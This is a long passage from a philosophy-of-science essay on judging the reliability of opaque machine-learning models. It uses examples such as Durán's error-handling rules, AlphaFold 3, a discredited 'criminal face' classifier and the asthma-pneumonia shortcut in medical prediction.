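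Rathkopf and Heinrichs think testers can't foresee such errors because people and networks arrange categories differently. To a person, a hippopotamus is a bit like an elephant and nothing like a cube, so a tester looking for likely confusions will try elephants rather than cubes. They conclude that nobody can anticipate strange errors without a general theory of how networks produce them, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner has called for. This comes close to step 3, although a general theory of networks is different from knowledge of what one network computes.

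Humphreys suggested putting a limit on strangeness. If *g*(*X*) is the model's output for an input *X*, and δ is the largest departure from the truth that the scientific community will tolerate, then a reliable model must satisfy

distance between *g*(*X*) and the truth ≤ δ, for every input *X*

Rathkopf and Heinrichs see two difficulties. Testers try only some of the inputs, so they can't be certain that the limit holds for all of them (how tightly tests can bound the rate of a rare error is a statistical question). The limit might also exclude a model in favour of a less accurate one that makes no strange mistakes.

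It is not entirely clear which errors Humphreys' argument covers. Durán notes that Humphreys gave no rule for telling serious errors from others, and assumes that the relevant community can recognise them. He adds that no moral or political feature defines them. But Durán's opening example is an algorithm that identifies the wrong person as the suspect in a crime. Confusing two similar faces is very different from confusing a cube with a hippopotamus, and this error seems serious mainly because of what may happen to the person misidentified.

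### Durán's rules for dealing with serious errors

Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem for reliabilists, but denies that a single serious error must end trust in an algorithm. He advises tracing the error to a fault in the reliability indicators, which may have been inadequate, incorrect or missing, and proposes a rule for each fault. He also proposes a rule for errors that are mere accidents.

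An accident can spoil a single calculation, for instance when electromagnetic interference flips a bit in a computer's memory. Durán calls this "epistemic bad luck" and compares it to a student who understands the mathematics but guesses wrongly on one exam question. To separate accidents from flaws, he would run the algorithm at least twice, independently and under similar conditions. If a random fault causes a particular error once in 1,000 runs, two independent runs will both show it only once in a million. A repeated error is therefore strong evidence of a systematic flaw.

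A tester can apply this rule while knowing little about the algorithm, but won't learn much from it. A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image, so Classifier B would repeat all its mistakes, and the tester would still not know what caused them or which other images it would get wrong. If a system produces its answers partly at random, an error may not recur even when a flaw caused it. Suppose a flaw causes a serious error in 20 per cent of runs on some input. The next two runs will both look fine 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and a tester could easily dismiss the error as bad luck. With either kind of system, an error has to occur before anyone can try to repeat it.

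Durán's rule for inadequate indicators, the rule of conditional reliability, is more ambitious. An indicator is inadequate if it supports an algorithm's reliability only in limited circumstances. Durán imagines a face-recognition algorithm whose developers followed industry standards, kept a good database of passport photographs and excluded pictures that were too dark or too bright. Then people start wearing masks because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the rule, the old indicators carry over to the new setting only if the methods and standards behind them are reliable there too. If they aren't, users should suspend their trust until people stop wearing masks or the developers extend the method to masked faces. Just as someone whose eyesight is reliable on a clear day can wait for fog to lift, users need not abandon the algorithm for good.

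The rule gives little guidance when stated so generally, because users are trying to find out whether the methods are reliable in the new setting. Durán's example gives more guidance. The imagined algorithm measures distances between the eyes, nose, mouth and jawline, and a mask hides most of these features. Users who know this have a good reason, based on how the algorithm works, to suspend their trust.

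Even without knowing how a face-recognition algorithm works, anyone can see that a mask hides half the face and that passport photographs don't include masks. That is enough to justify new tests. But it is equally a reason to suspend every other face-recognition algorithm, including one that looks only at the area around the eyes and would still work. People who don't know what information an algorithm uses can still be cautious, but they will sometimes be cautious about the wrong things.

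Unlike the repeat-run rule, conditional reliability can help before the first serious failure. Border officials could suspend the algorithm on the day masks appear. But masks are easy to see. If an update to a scanner's software left a new, invisible pattern on X-rays, no one would have reason to suspend the classifier that depended on the old pattern.

An incorrect indicator is one that should never have counted as support for the algorithm. Durán's main example is Wu and Zhang's face classifier, but he also includes the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the system that tracked motion had to convert the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large because Ariane 5's flight path differed from Ariane 4's. The rocket veered off course, began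 to break up and destroyed itself. The software had worked on every relevant Ariane 4 flight and in all the Ariane 5 tests.

Durán's response to incorrect indicators is an anti-defeat clause. A person may go on relying on an indicator unless a better one is available to them that would make them give up their belief in the output, in which case they must switch. For Ariane 5, the better indicator would have considered whether the system could handle the larger numbers. Durán treats the case under incorrect indicators, and not as possible bad luck, because a reviewer used it to point out that repeating a run is not always possible or sensible. The case might fit better under inadequate indicators, since the software was dependable on one rocket and then the conditions changed, much as they did with the masks.

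Durán says that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program against its specification, would have caught the fault. This check requires access to the code, which in ordinary software shows what the program computes. But an engineer who knew only that the new rocket would fly differently could have run the software with the velocities planned for Ariane 5, and the same overflow would presumably have appeared. Either method could have revealed the fault before launch, provided someone asked what was different about this rocket.

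The clause can be read in two ways, depending on what "available" means. Before anyone suspects the marker, the hospital's developers could cover the corner of each image in an afternoon, and the result would end their trust in B. If an indicator is available whenever people could easily use it, the developers have already lost their justification for trusting B, but the clause gives them no warning of this. If an indicator is available only once they have thought of it, they may trust B until someone thinks of the marker, and the clause doesn't require them to do anything before then.

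Goldman's original theory contained a similar condition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some problems with it. Suppose Alice sees a vase and believes it is red, but a friend tells her that it is a white vase under red lights. On Goldman's account, her belief loses its justification because she would give it up if she used another reliable process available to her, believing her friend. Jack Lyons and Bob Beddor have both objected that this condition handles cases badly when one defeater defeats another, as when Alice learns that her friend was joking. Durán addresses this by adding a second clause, which requires that no further indicator undermine the better one. He also says that people need not revisit beliefs they formed under the old indicator. That seems too lenient, since a hospital that found out about the marker would want to recheck the patients B had already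 cleared.

Sometimes nobody has a suitable indicator. Durán's example is NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug user who shopped around for prescriptions, because the records listed her pets' medicines under her name. The people who vouched for the system had no indicator sensitive to this kind of error.

No technical rule can easily supply an indicator that nobody has thought of, so Durán turns to the scientific community. He wants its debate and scrutiny to take precedence over the other indicators when necessary, as a sort of precautionary principle. In Kathryn's case, doctors should have compared the flag with her medical history. He concedes that checking every output would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm, and reserves such checks for critical cases like hers. He also calls the proposal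 a partial return to a human-centred epistemology.

A doctor can make this check without knowing how NarxCare works, and it can protect a patient even before anyone knows about the problem with pets. But only a flag prompts the check. If a patient is at risk but receives a low score, the doctor has no reason to look, so the error can go unnoticed.

Durán remarks that NarxCare was reliable for all cases except Kathryn's. But other people have pets too, and the system would presumably misjudge anyone whose records had the same defect. He similarly says that BenevolentAI remains reliable except for immunodeficient patients, whom baricitinib could harm. Narrowing an algorithm's range of application after a failure is often sensible. But if people do it after every failure, they can call any algorithm reliable for all the cases in which it hasn't yet gone wrong, which doesn't help the next patient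 judge whether it will go wrong for them.

### Whether learning from failure is enough

Durán's best defence is that all scientific standards develop through correction. In the 2026 chapter, he describes reliability indicators as provisional. On his account, no single indicator guarantees reliability, old ones lose their appeal as new ones are found, and an algorithm that keeps failing eventually counts as unreliable. He sees this as part of the self-correction found throughout science. Anyone who insists that testers must know beforehand which tests are relevant is asking for more than most sciences had when they began.

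Weather forecasting supports this reply. Forecasts have become more reliable over the past few decades, but it was reasonable to use the earlier ones too. Forecasters could compare each prediction with the next day's weather, which didn't depend on the forecast. They made many predictions and learned of their mistakes quickly, and most of those mistakes did limited harm.

Other uses of algorithms lack some of these advantages. Durán himself describes how forensic experts can tolerate an occasional error in face recognition because other evidence, above all DNA, helps identify the culprit. But when there is no DNA and the algorithm becomes an independent source of knowledge, there may be nothing to reveal that it has named the wrong person. If the mistake goes unnoticed, the court will record a conviction and the algorithm's track record will look as good as before. The Ariane 5 failure was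 obvious, but only because the rocket was lost.

After finding an error, people must also work out which indicator is at fault. Durán takes his classification of errors from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes faults in the program, faults in the method and changes in the environment. Pearl was complaining that when deep learning fails, people can't tell which of the three has happened. Durán's rules depend on telling them apart, since users should suspend their trust if the environment has changed and replace the indicator if the method was wrong. Investigators could trace the Ariane 5 failure to a particular conversion in the code, but if classifier B starts failing at a new hospital, its developers have no such line to find. They may well discover the marker by comparing the images the classifier gets right with those it gets wrong, but they would first have to think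 of the marker as a possible cause.

In that situation, waiting for failures only postpones the question of which differences matter. But answering that question doesn't necessarily require looking inside the model. Someone who knew how clinics and pharmacies record medicines for animals could have predicted Kathryn's problem before NarxCare flagged anyone.

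## The reply that knowledge of the phenomenon is enough

Kathryn's case suggests a second reply to the objection, because someone could have foreseen her problem without knowing how NarxCare calculates a score. People who generalise from cases like hers think that judging which tests are relevant requires only domain knowledge.

### How the phenomenon settles what to test

On this view, the relevant validation depends on what people want to use the model for. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. She thinks they should not try to confirm it as a whole, because they usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. A model can be adequate on a single occasion, perhaps by luck. In the stronger sense that reliability requires, a model is adequate for a purpose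 in a given context of use if and only if people who use it in that context are very likely to achieve the purpose. The context includes the users, their method and the circumstances.

Parker's example is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause along a coast. Forecasters want to predict whether the surge at certain places will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours. They can already tell from this purpose that they should compare the model's 48-hour predictions with past surges at those places, using their normal procedure. The model's success at some other task might not be especially relevant. Climate scientists reason similarly. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

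The reply gives a simple rule for perturbations. Let T(x) be the true answer for a case x, f(x) the model's answer, and x′ the same case after a tester has changed something about it.

If T(x′) = T(x), then f(x′) should equal f(x). If T(x′) differs from T(x), then f(x′) should differ too, and in the same way.

Rotating the photograph of a mole and altering the mole's border are both tests of this kind. Choosing them requires knowledge of T, the truth about moles, but not of how f works.

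According to this reply, a model can be applied wherever the phenomenon behaves the same way. Parker's forecasters use their model in a climate like today's, and a meteorologist could warn them that a warmer climate might produce different surges. This is the least secure of the three inferences, because a disease can look the same in two hospitals while a classifier that relies on ward markers works in only one of them.

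Parker's view also leaves some room for the objection. She notes that a purpose can include a condition on how people achieve it, such as predicting an event for roughly the right reasons. A hospital that adopted this purpose for its X-ray classifier would have to find out what the classifier based its predictions on. In a later chapter, *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists the opacity of models among the obstacles to evaluating them.

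Durán supports the reply in his account of expert knowledge. He points out that physicians, chemists and biologists help to develop algorithms with little or no idea how engineers implement the key features, and he considers their expertise crucial for judging reliability. In one of his examples, programmers can easily define health by statistical norms for the body, but a community that believes blood transfusions are harmful will regard anyone who has had one as unhealthy. Only someone who knows the community can see that the definition does not suit it.

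Durán's other relevant indicator is knowledge-based integration, meaning the connections with accepted science that his imagined BenevolentAI* lacked. He calls an algorithm without such connections "just a bunch of data analysis". But he relies on knowledge of how a model is built as well as domain knowledge, since his category of expert knowledge includes choosing the number of layers in a network.

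### Catching a model's mistakes from outside

Charles Rathkopf, who wrote about strange errors with Heinrichs, has since applied a similar idea to generative models. These produce complex outputs, such as the structure of a molecule or a map of the weather, instead of a single label. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2025) argues that such models will always hallucinate, meaning they will sometimes misrepresent the phenomenon in ways that don't come from errors in their data. One reason is the number of possibilities. There are about 10^130 possible sequences of 100 amino acids, so no set of training examples could determine what every protein looks like. Rathkopf thinks scientists can still draw reliable conclusions if they surround the model with a workflow that filters its outputs or indicates how far to trust them.

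His first case is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of the structure of proteins and their interactions with other molecules. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a neat, compact shape for stretches of protein that have no stable shape. Biochemists know that these disordered stretches tend to stay loose and exposed to the surrounding fluid. The developers therefore made the system generate many candidate structures and rank them, with a bonus for exposed segments and a penalty for overlapping atoms. The system also gives each part of the chosen structure a confidence score. The developers tested these scores on proteins outside the training data and found that low scores identify disordered regions.

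Rathkopf uses this case to answer Alvarado's third challenge, about opacity and error. As Rathkopf describes it, the challenge is that people who rely on a model in rigorous work must know how and why it fails, and they generally can't know this about a deep network because they can't trace its errors to a particular step. Rathkopf replies that they need enough information about the conditions in which errors occur, and enough independent knowledge of the phenomenon to catch them, but don't have to trace them.

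This is a good answer to the demand for tracing, but it implies that biochemistry alone is not enough. A biochemist can say that a compact disordered region is wrong, but somebody had to look at AlphaFold 3's outputs to learn that it tends to produce such regions. That is knowledge of the model's behaviour, though not of its mechanism. The confidence scores also come from part of the same network, so people have to trust them on the basis of tests.

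Rathkopf's second case is SEEDS, a weather model that starts from a few conventional forecasts and generates many more, typically 512. Each is a map of one way the weather might turn out. Some maps may combine temperatures and pressures that could not occur together, and the developers of SEEDS acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A few bad maps do little harm, because if five of the 512 are wrong, the share that predict rain will be off by at most one percentage point. But if 100 maps contain the same mistake, the share could be off by almost 20 points. Rathkopf therefore adds the condition that hallucinations must not be too common or too closely correlated.

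Meteorologists can't tell from their knowledge of the weather whether a model's mistakes are correlated. The developers of SEEDS had to compare its forecasts with weather data they had held back. Rathkopf adds that judging whether future conditions are similar enough to the tested ones takes background knowledge of the conditions that influence *forecasting performance*, which may differ from those that influence the weather. An old-fashioned weather model and a neural network could respond differently to the same change in climate.

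Rathkopf also limits his claim to fields where scientists already know a lot about the phenomenon. He says that where they don't, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow around a generative model.

### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Wu and Zhang's face classifier is a useful test of the reply because critics found faults in it without examining the network. Durán also rejects the classifier, despite its high score. Wu and Zhang (2016) collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. They took the 1,126 photographs of non-criminals from the internet. Of the 730 photographs of criminals, 330 came from police notices about wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang cropped every photograph to the face and upper neck and converted it to an 80-by-80-pixel greyscale image.

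Their best classifier was AlexNet, an existing image network. They retrained all its layers and kept its architecture (Durán says they modified it, which does not match their account). They divided the photographs into ten parts, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The network classified 89.51 per cent of the photographs correctly. Someone who called every man a non-criminal would have been right 60.7 per cent of the time.

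The network's other score, 0.954, is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen photograph from the criminal group above a randomly chosen one from the non-criminal group. Durán misreads this as an accuracy of 95 per cent.

Wu and Zhang reasonably concluded from their test with random labels that the two groups of photographs really differed. But random labels break the connection between a photograph's label and everything else about it, including the man's criminal record, his expression and where the photograph came from. The test therefore could not show which of these the network had used.

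They also worried that different cameras might leave faint traces in the images, so they added random noise to drown these out. At the highest noise level, the network was still right 76.88 per cent of the time. Adding noise was a sensible way to deal with camera traces, but it would not have hidden whether someone was smiling.

Durán's objection that criminology doesn't connect crime with faces holds however well the network scored. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, argue that nobody could even label the photographs coherently. They imagine five pictures of the same person: before thinking of a crime, after deciding to commit it, after committing it, in prison and after release. To label them, a developer would need a theory of when crime, or the intention to commit it, shows in a face, and no plausible theory exists. What counts as a crime also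 varies with time and place.

Knowledge of the purpose matters as well. Wu and Zhang themselves oppose any practical use of the classifier, and they calculated what would happen if someone applied it to the public. They assumed that it flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of non-criminals, and that 0.36 per cent of people are criminals. Then

P(criminal | flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044

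So about 96 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent. In Parker's terms, the classifier would be inadequate for finding criminals even if its reported error rates held everywhere. Anyone can work this out from the crime rate and the error rates, without knowing what the network computes.

Domain experts can be wrong. In the nineteenth century, Cesare Lombroso founded a school of criminology on the belief that criminals are born with recognisable features. One of his followers would have found Wu and Zhang's results plausible. Bowyer and colleagues say that later researchers discredited Lombroso's work because he had not used valid control groups. The reply is therefore only as reliable as the current theory of the phenomenon.

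Criminology also doesn't explain why the network scored so well, so the critics looked at the photographs. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for a university course, suggests that the non-criminals were smiling. Many of their pictures probably came from professional websites, where people want to make a good impression, while the police supplied ordinary identity photographs of the criminals. Wu and Zhang had reported that the two groups differed in the curve of the upper lip, the distance between the eyes and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth. A smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, so it could explain two of the three differences.

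Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminals as more relaxed rather than smiling. They said they had controlled for obvious expressions but not faint ones. They also admitted they could not control for the men's socioeconomic status and suspected the classifier would have done worse if they had.

The critics at Calling Bullshit stress that they did not need to examine the algorithm. They did use the list of facial measurements, but Wu and Zhang had obtained it by running a separate method on the photographs. The measurements describe how the two groups of photographs differ, not what the network computes. The critics therefore have a plausible explanation of the score but have not shown that the network relied on smiles.

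Another suspicion, that the algorithm had learned from clothing, turned out to be mistaken. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* points out that the sample "criminals" wore T-shirts and the "non-criminals" wore suits, a difference that a powerful algorithm would easily pick up. Wu and Zhang answered that they had cropped the pictures to the faces before training. The published pictures made the suspicion reasonable, and only someone who knew how Wu and Zhang had prepared the data could dismiss it.

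Bowyer and colleagues showed how easily this kind of mistake can produce a high score. They examined a similar study in which Hashemi and Hall reported 97 per cent accuracy, using police mugshots as the criminals and five other collections as the non-criminals. Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate 1,721 of the mugshots from 1,721 photographs in another public collection, and it was right on 95.86 per cent of the photographs they had held back. When they tried it on 689 faces from a third collection, few if any of which belonged to convicted criminals, it classified 63 per cent of them as criminal.

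People had reason to doubt these classifiers because of what they knew about crime, and could suspect what was wrong from what they knew about the data. Nobody needed to know what the networks computed. So the case supports the reply, provided that knowing where a developer got the photographs is part of knowing the phenomenon.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In a well-known medical case, people overlooked some of the faults even though the right kind of expertise was available. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on the ranking measure described above, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler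 statistical method. A third method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

The rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that treated asthmatics as outpatients because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered that risk.

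An ordinary held-out test would not have exposed this, since the asthmatic patients in the test data had received intensive care too. On Parker's view, the models could be adequate for predicting deaths under the usual care but inadequate for deciding who needs that care. Durán similarly says that physicians often assume such predictions are for patients who all receive the same basic care.

Medical knowledge is therefore enough to explain why the rule was dangerous. But the rule was discovered because one of the models was readable. Caruana and colleagues call it counterintuitive, though they don't record who first noticed it. No one saw the pattern in the neural networks. The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too, since the rule-based system had learned it from the data.

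The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, for instance by removing that feature and retraining, but they decided against using them because they didn't know what else might need correcting. Perhaps pregnant women had also received especially careful treatment, so that a network would wrongly rate them as safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct that by changing the weight it gave to that feature.

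Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model adds up separate contributions from each feature and from a few pairs of features, and doctors can look at each contribution on a graph. It showed the asthma pattern again, as well as a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that nobody noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based system had learned no rule about it. Doctors therefore had no chance to question the idea that chest pain protects people from pneumonia, although any doctor could have done so.

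A defender of the reply can say that the researchers didn't need a readable model. They could have taken a patient's record, changed "no asthma" to "asthma" and seen whether the network's estimate of the risk went down. They wouldn't have had to suspect asthma beforehand, because they could have varied each of the dataset's 46 features in turn and asked a doctor about the results. There are only 1,035 pairs, so they could have tried those too.

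This would probably have worked for the pneumonia data, but it does not work for images. One of Wu and Zhang's small photographs has 6,400 pixels and more than 20 million pairs of pixels, and no criminologist has an opinion about how a single pixel should affect the classification. Testers have to decide which larger patterns to vary, which requires some idea of what the network might be using.

The case also doesn't show that people need insight into the model they want to use. The people involved read a different model trained on the same data. They learned about the data from it and used that to draw a conclusion about the neural networks.

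### Things no expert would think to vary

The main objection to this reply is that a model may depend on something that an expert on the phenomenon would never think to change. In Hashemi and Hall's photographs, for example, Bowyer and colleagues noticed that the mugshots were in one file format and the other pictures in another. The mugshots were also scans of printed photographs, all made with the same model of camera. A criminologist has little reason to think about file formats. If asked, the criminologist would say that saving a photograph in a different format shouldn't change the model's answer. But the same is true of countless other changes, and the rule for perturbations doesn't specify which to try.

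Defenders can answer that domain knowledge includes knowledge of measurement and data collection. Some philosophers of science would agree. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, describe data as the product of a process of inquiry and say that we should evaluate data relative to particular purposes. Rathkopf similarly says that drawing good conclusions about a phenomenon requires attention to how researchers constructed the data set.

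It would be odd to call someone an expert on diagnosing X-rays if they knew nothing about X-ray machines. But knowledge of how data were produced can be far from ordinary expertise, as the pneumonia data show. About 91 per cent of the patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered 0 whenever the heart rate was normal or nobody had measured it, so there were no values between 40 and 120. A cardiologist knows what a normal heart rate is but would not know about this convention. Caruana and colleagues discovered it only because their readable model produced an odd-looking graph.

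Widening domain knowledge in this way also makes it harder to distinguish from knowledge of how a model was built. The way police forces take identity photographs is a fact about measurement, but Wu and Zhang's use of internet photographs for their non-criminals is part of how they built one classifier. If both count as domain knowledge, the claim that knowing the phenomenon is enough becomes the much weaker claim that people can judge reliability without knowing the model's mechanism, as long as they can draw on any other kind of knowledge. Computational reliabilists can accept this weaker claim.

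In practice, the people who judge the model may also not be the ones who know how the data came about. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluation when the people who use the data are not those who generated them. Wu and Zhang were in this position. They could not control for socioeconomic status because the background information was confidential and they had no access to it. Durán thinks that a team can notice what one member overlooks, but this only helps if someone on the team has the information.

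Defenders could also widen the domain whenever somebody discovers that something else matters, such as file formats. The reply could then never be wrong, but it wouldn't help testers before such a discovery.

Bowyer and colleagues suggest a better way to use knowledge of data collection. They propose that journals reject any study in which pictures with different labels all come from different sources. For those who still want to look for criminality in faces, they suggest comparing identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. The camera, lighting and file format are the same for everyone in a group photograph, so a classifier can't use them to tell the two people apart, and the researchers don't have to know which of these cues it would have used.

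This is the best case for the reply, since it deals with shortcuts nobody has identified. But it works only if developers can choose how they collect their data. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care to get better data. The developers of the pneumonia models had to use existing records, in which the risk of each disease was mixed up with the care hospitals gave to people who had it. People found the patterns for asthma, lung disease and chest pain in those records by reading a model.

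## The view that partial knowledge of the workings is needed

The people who read the pneumonia model learned where it would be dangerous from a few facts about it, such as that a history of asthma lowered its estimate of the risk. They did not have to follow every calculation.

Several philosophers accept all three steps of the objection, so they hold that whoever chooses and weighs the tests must know something about how the model works. But they require far less than full transparency, and some think it is enough to know how developers built the model. The history of scientific instruments is a good test of this position, because scientists have often relied on devices they did not understand.

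### Instruments that people used before they understood them

People used microscopes for about two centuries with a mistaken idea of how they work. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking supposes that nobody understood them before the physicist Ernst Abbe. In 1873 Abbe explained that the image depends on both the bending of light by lenses and diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine detail.

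Hacking concludes that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. Hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. They learn to see through the instrument by doing things with it, such as pushing a tiny glass needle through a cell wall and watching the fluid come out. Users can also learn from experience to ignore the lopsided fringes that one kind of microscope puts around objects, even if they don't know the optics that explains them.

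Some of the history Hacking tells is less encouraging. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, because he thought people each see something different in obscure images. Microscopists were still debating in the 1860s whether certain globules, which in fact came from the instrument, belonged to living material. Practice may teach users to recognise such artefacts, but it can take a long time.

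Another of Hacking's arguments relies on some knowledge of the instruments. Electron microscopes and fluorescence microscopes both show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. The two instruments use very different physical processes, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same artefact. A biologist can make this argument without mastering the theory of either microscope, but has to know that they work differently. Ten neural networks trained on the same X-rays do not give such independent support, since they could all be relying on the marker.

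Some observations require more theory than that. *The Theory-Dependence of the Use of Instruments in Science* (2022) examines an early use of the electron microscope to observe dislocations, which are faults in the regular arrangement of atoms in a crystal. The scientists needed the theory of the microscope to interpret what they saw, so Hacking's claim that users don't need theory is too general. Needing the theory did not make their reasoning circular, and they could still argue strongly for their results, the theory of dislocations and the theory of the microscope at the same time.

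A radiologist could imitate Hacking's needle by adding an artificial shadow to the lungs in an X-ray and checking whether the classifier responds. A response would show that the classifier can detect the shadow, but it would not reveal what else the classifier responds to, such as the ward marker.

Scientists could not check thermometers against something they had made themselves. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. To infer a temperature from the height of a liquid in a tube, a scientist needs a law that connects the two. But testing that law requires measuring the temperature by some other means, and every other thermometer depends on a law of the same sort.

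Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water, even when instrument makers marked them all to read 0 at the first and 100 at the second. According to NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, when a mercury thermometer showed 50°C, an alcohol thermometer showed 44°C and one filled with water showed 26°C.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) reports that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Regnault could therefore reject mercury as a standard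 for precise work, but he had not proved that the air thermometer was correct. According to the NYU notes, he also did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature, and he made his comparisons only up to about 340°C.

Regnault's method works well on the two X-ray classifiers from the earlier example. At the original hospital, they give the same answer on about 1,810 of the 2,000 images. On 2,000 images from other hospitals, where B does no better than chance, they agree on only about 1,000. The developers could discover this drop without looking inside either network or knowing which of the new patients have the disease, and they could conclude that at least one classifier can't be trusted there.

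However, they would not know which one. If both classifiers had learned to use the marker, they would agree perfectly at every hospital but be wrong half the time outside the first. Regnault faced the same limit, since thermometers can agree and still be wrong. He also used some knowledge of how thermometers are built, because the idea of varying the glass depended on it.

In *Calibration: Modelling the Measurement Process* (2017), the philosopher Eran Tal describes how technicians use this knowledge in calibration, which is how they work out what an instrument's readings mean. He distinguishes two forms of calibration. In black-box calibration, technicians treat the instrument as something that turns inputs into readings. They measure objects of known size and draw up a rule for converting readings into sizes. In white-box calibration, they also model the instrument's parts and work out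 how each could affect the reading.

Suppose technicians calibrate a steel caliper at 20°C, and an engineer then uses it at 30°C. Its scale has expanded, so it reads a 100-millimetre piece of quartz, which hardly expands at all, as about 0.012 millimetres too short. If the piece is steel, it expands with the scale and the error disappears. An engineer who knows that the caliper is steel can predict both results, but one who has only the conversion rule from the calibration would have to suspect that temperature matters and then repeat the calibration at 30°C.

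Tal argues that black-box calibration also relies on a model of the instrument, though a very simple one, because the technicians assume that anything they have left out won't matter when the instrument is used. Black-box calibration is sometimes impossible. The best atomic clocks, for example, can't be calibrated against a better clock, so physicists have to estimate the clocks' errors from a detailed model of how they work.

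A held-out test is a form of black-box calibration, and anyone who uses the classifier elsewhere assumes that the test results still hold there. With a caliper, one ordinary fact about its construction is enough to check that assumption. Developers can also list a neural network's parts, but they can't predict from that list how the network will react to a new scanner.

### Whether a neural network earns trust as an instrument does

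Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks whether the reasons for trusting instruments also apply to deep learning models (neural networks with many layers). He does not think a good test record is enough to justify trust. Developers can often train many networks that score equally well but behave differently in use, as A and B do. Some fields also have so many kinds of rare case that even a large test set will miss many of them.

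Duede therefore looks for a better reason in two kinds of instrument. The first kind works through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron in a gas, that electron frees others, and the resulting charge is large enough to detect. Under the right conditions, this happens by physical necessity. People can benefit from the process without understanding it. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH, and Galileo improved his telescopes although the optics of his time could not explain them. Users need only a good reason to believe that a reliable physical process connects the instrument to the world. *Experience generalized* similarly argues, in reply to Hacking, that a microscope's authority comes from the processes that connect it with what it shows.

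Duede thinks we can't justify trusting a neural network in this way. The network runs on a physical computer, but its output depends on the mathematical function it acquired in training rather than on a direct causal connection with the world.

The contrast is less sharp than Duede suggests. X-rays pass through the patient and leave an image, and the computer turns that image into an answer by a process as regular as any in a Geiger counter. Classifier B responds to the ward marker as dependably as litmus responds to acid. But acid turns litmus red in every laboratory, whereas the marker accompanies the disease in only one hospital. The alchemists relied on a law of nature, even though they couldn't state it. A network can learn laws of nature and local correlations equally well, and its test score doesn't show which it has learned.

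Duede's second kind of instrument carries out a procedure that people designed, as a computer simulation does. The computation may be too long to check, but scientists know the equations, the method for solving them and the conditions under which the method works. Duede uses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three things a person may know about a program: the general rules it follows, how its code carries out those rules, and what happened on a particular run. Scientists usually know the first two about a simulation, but they can inspect every number in a trained neural network and still not know its general rules, and Duede adds that there may be no such rules to find.

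He also does not think that people can trust a network the way they trust an expert. A physicist can reasonably trust a respected mathematician's proof of a theorem, but only because somebody can check it. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine those reasons.

Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but that the justification is of a new kind. He sees its beginnings in work that studies trained networks by observation and experiment, much as scientists study nature. But ruling out the familiar reasons for trust does not establish what the new ones must include. His point about test scores also applies mainly to untested conditions.

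### The link between a model and the phenomenon

The philosopher Emily Sullivan gives a more definite account of the missing knowledge. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she asks when a machine learning model can help scientists understand the phenomenon it models. She argues that the main obstacle is usually what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity.

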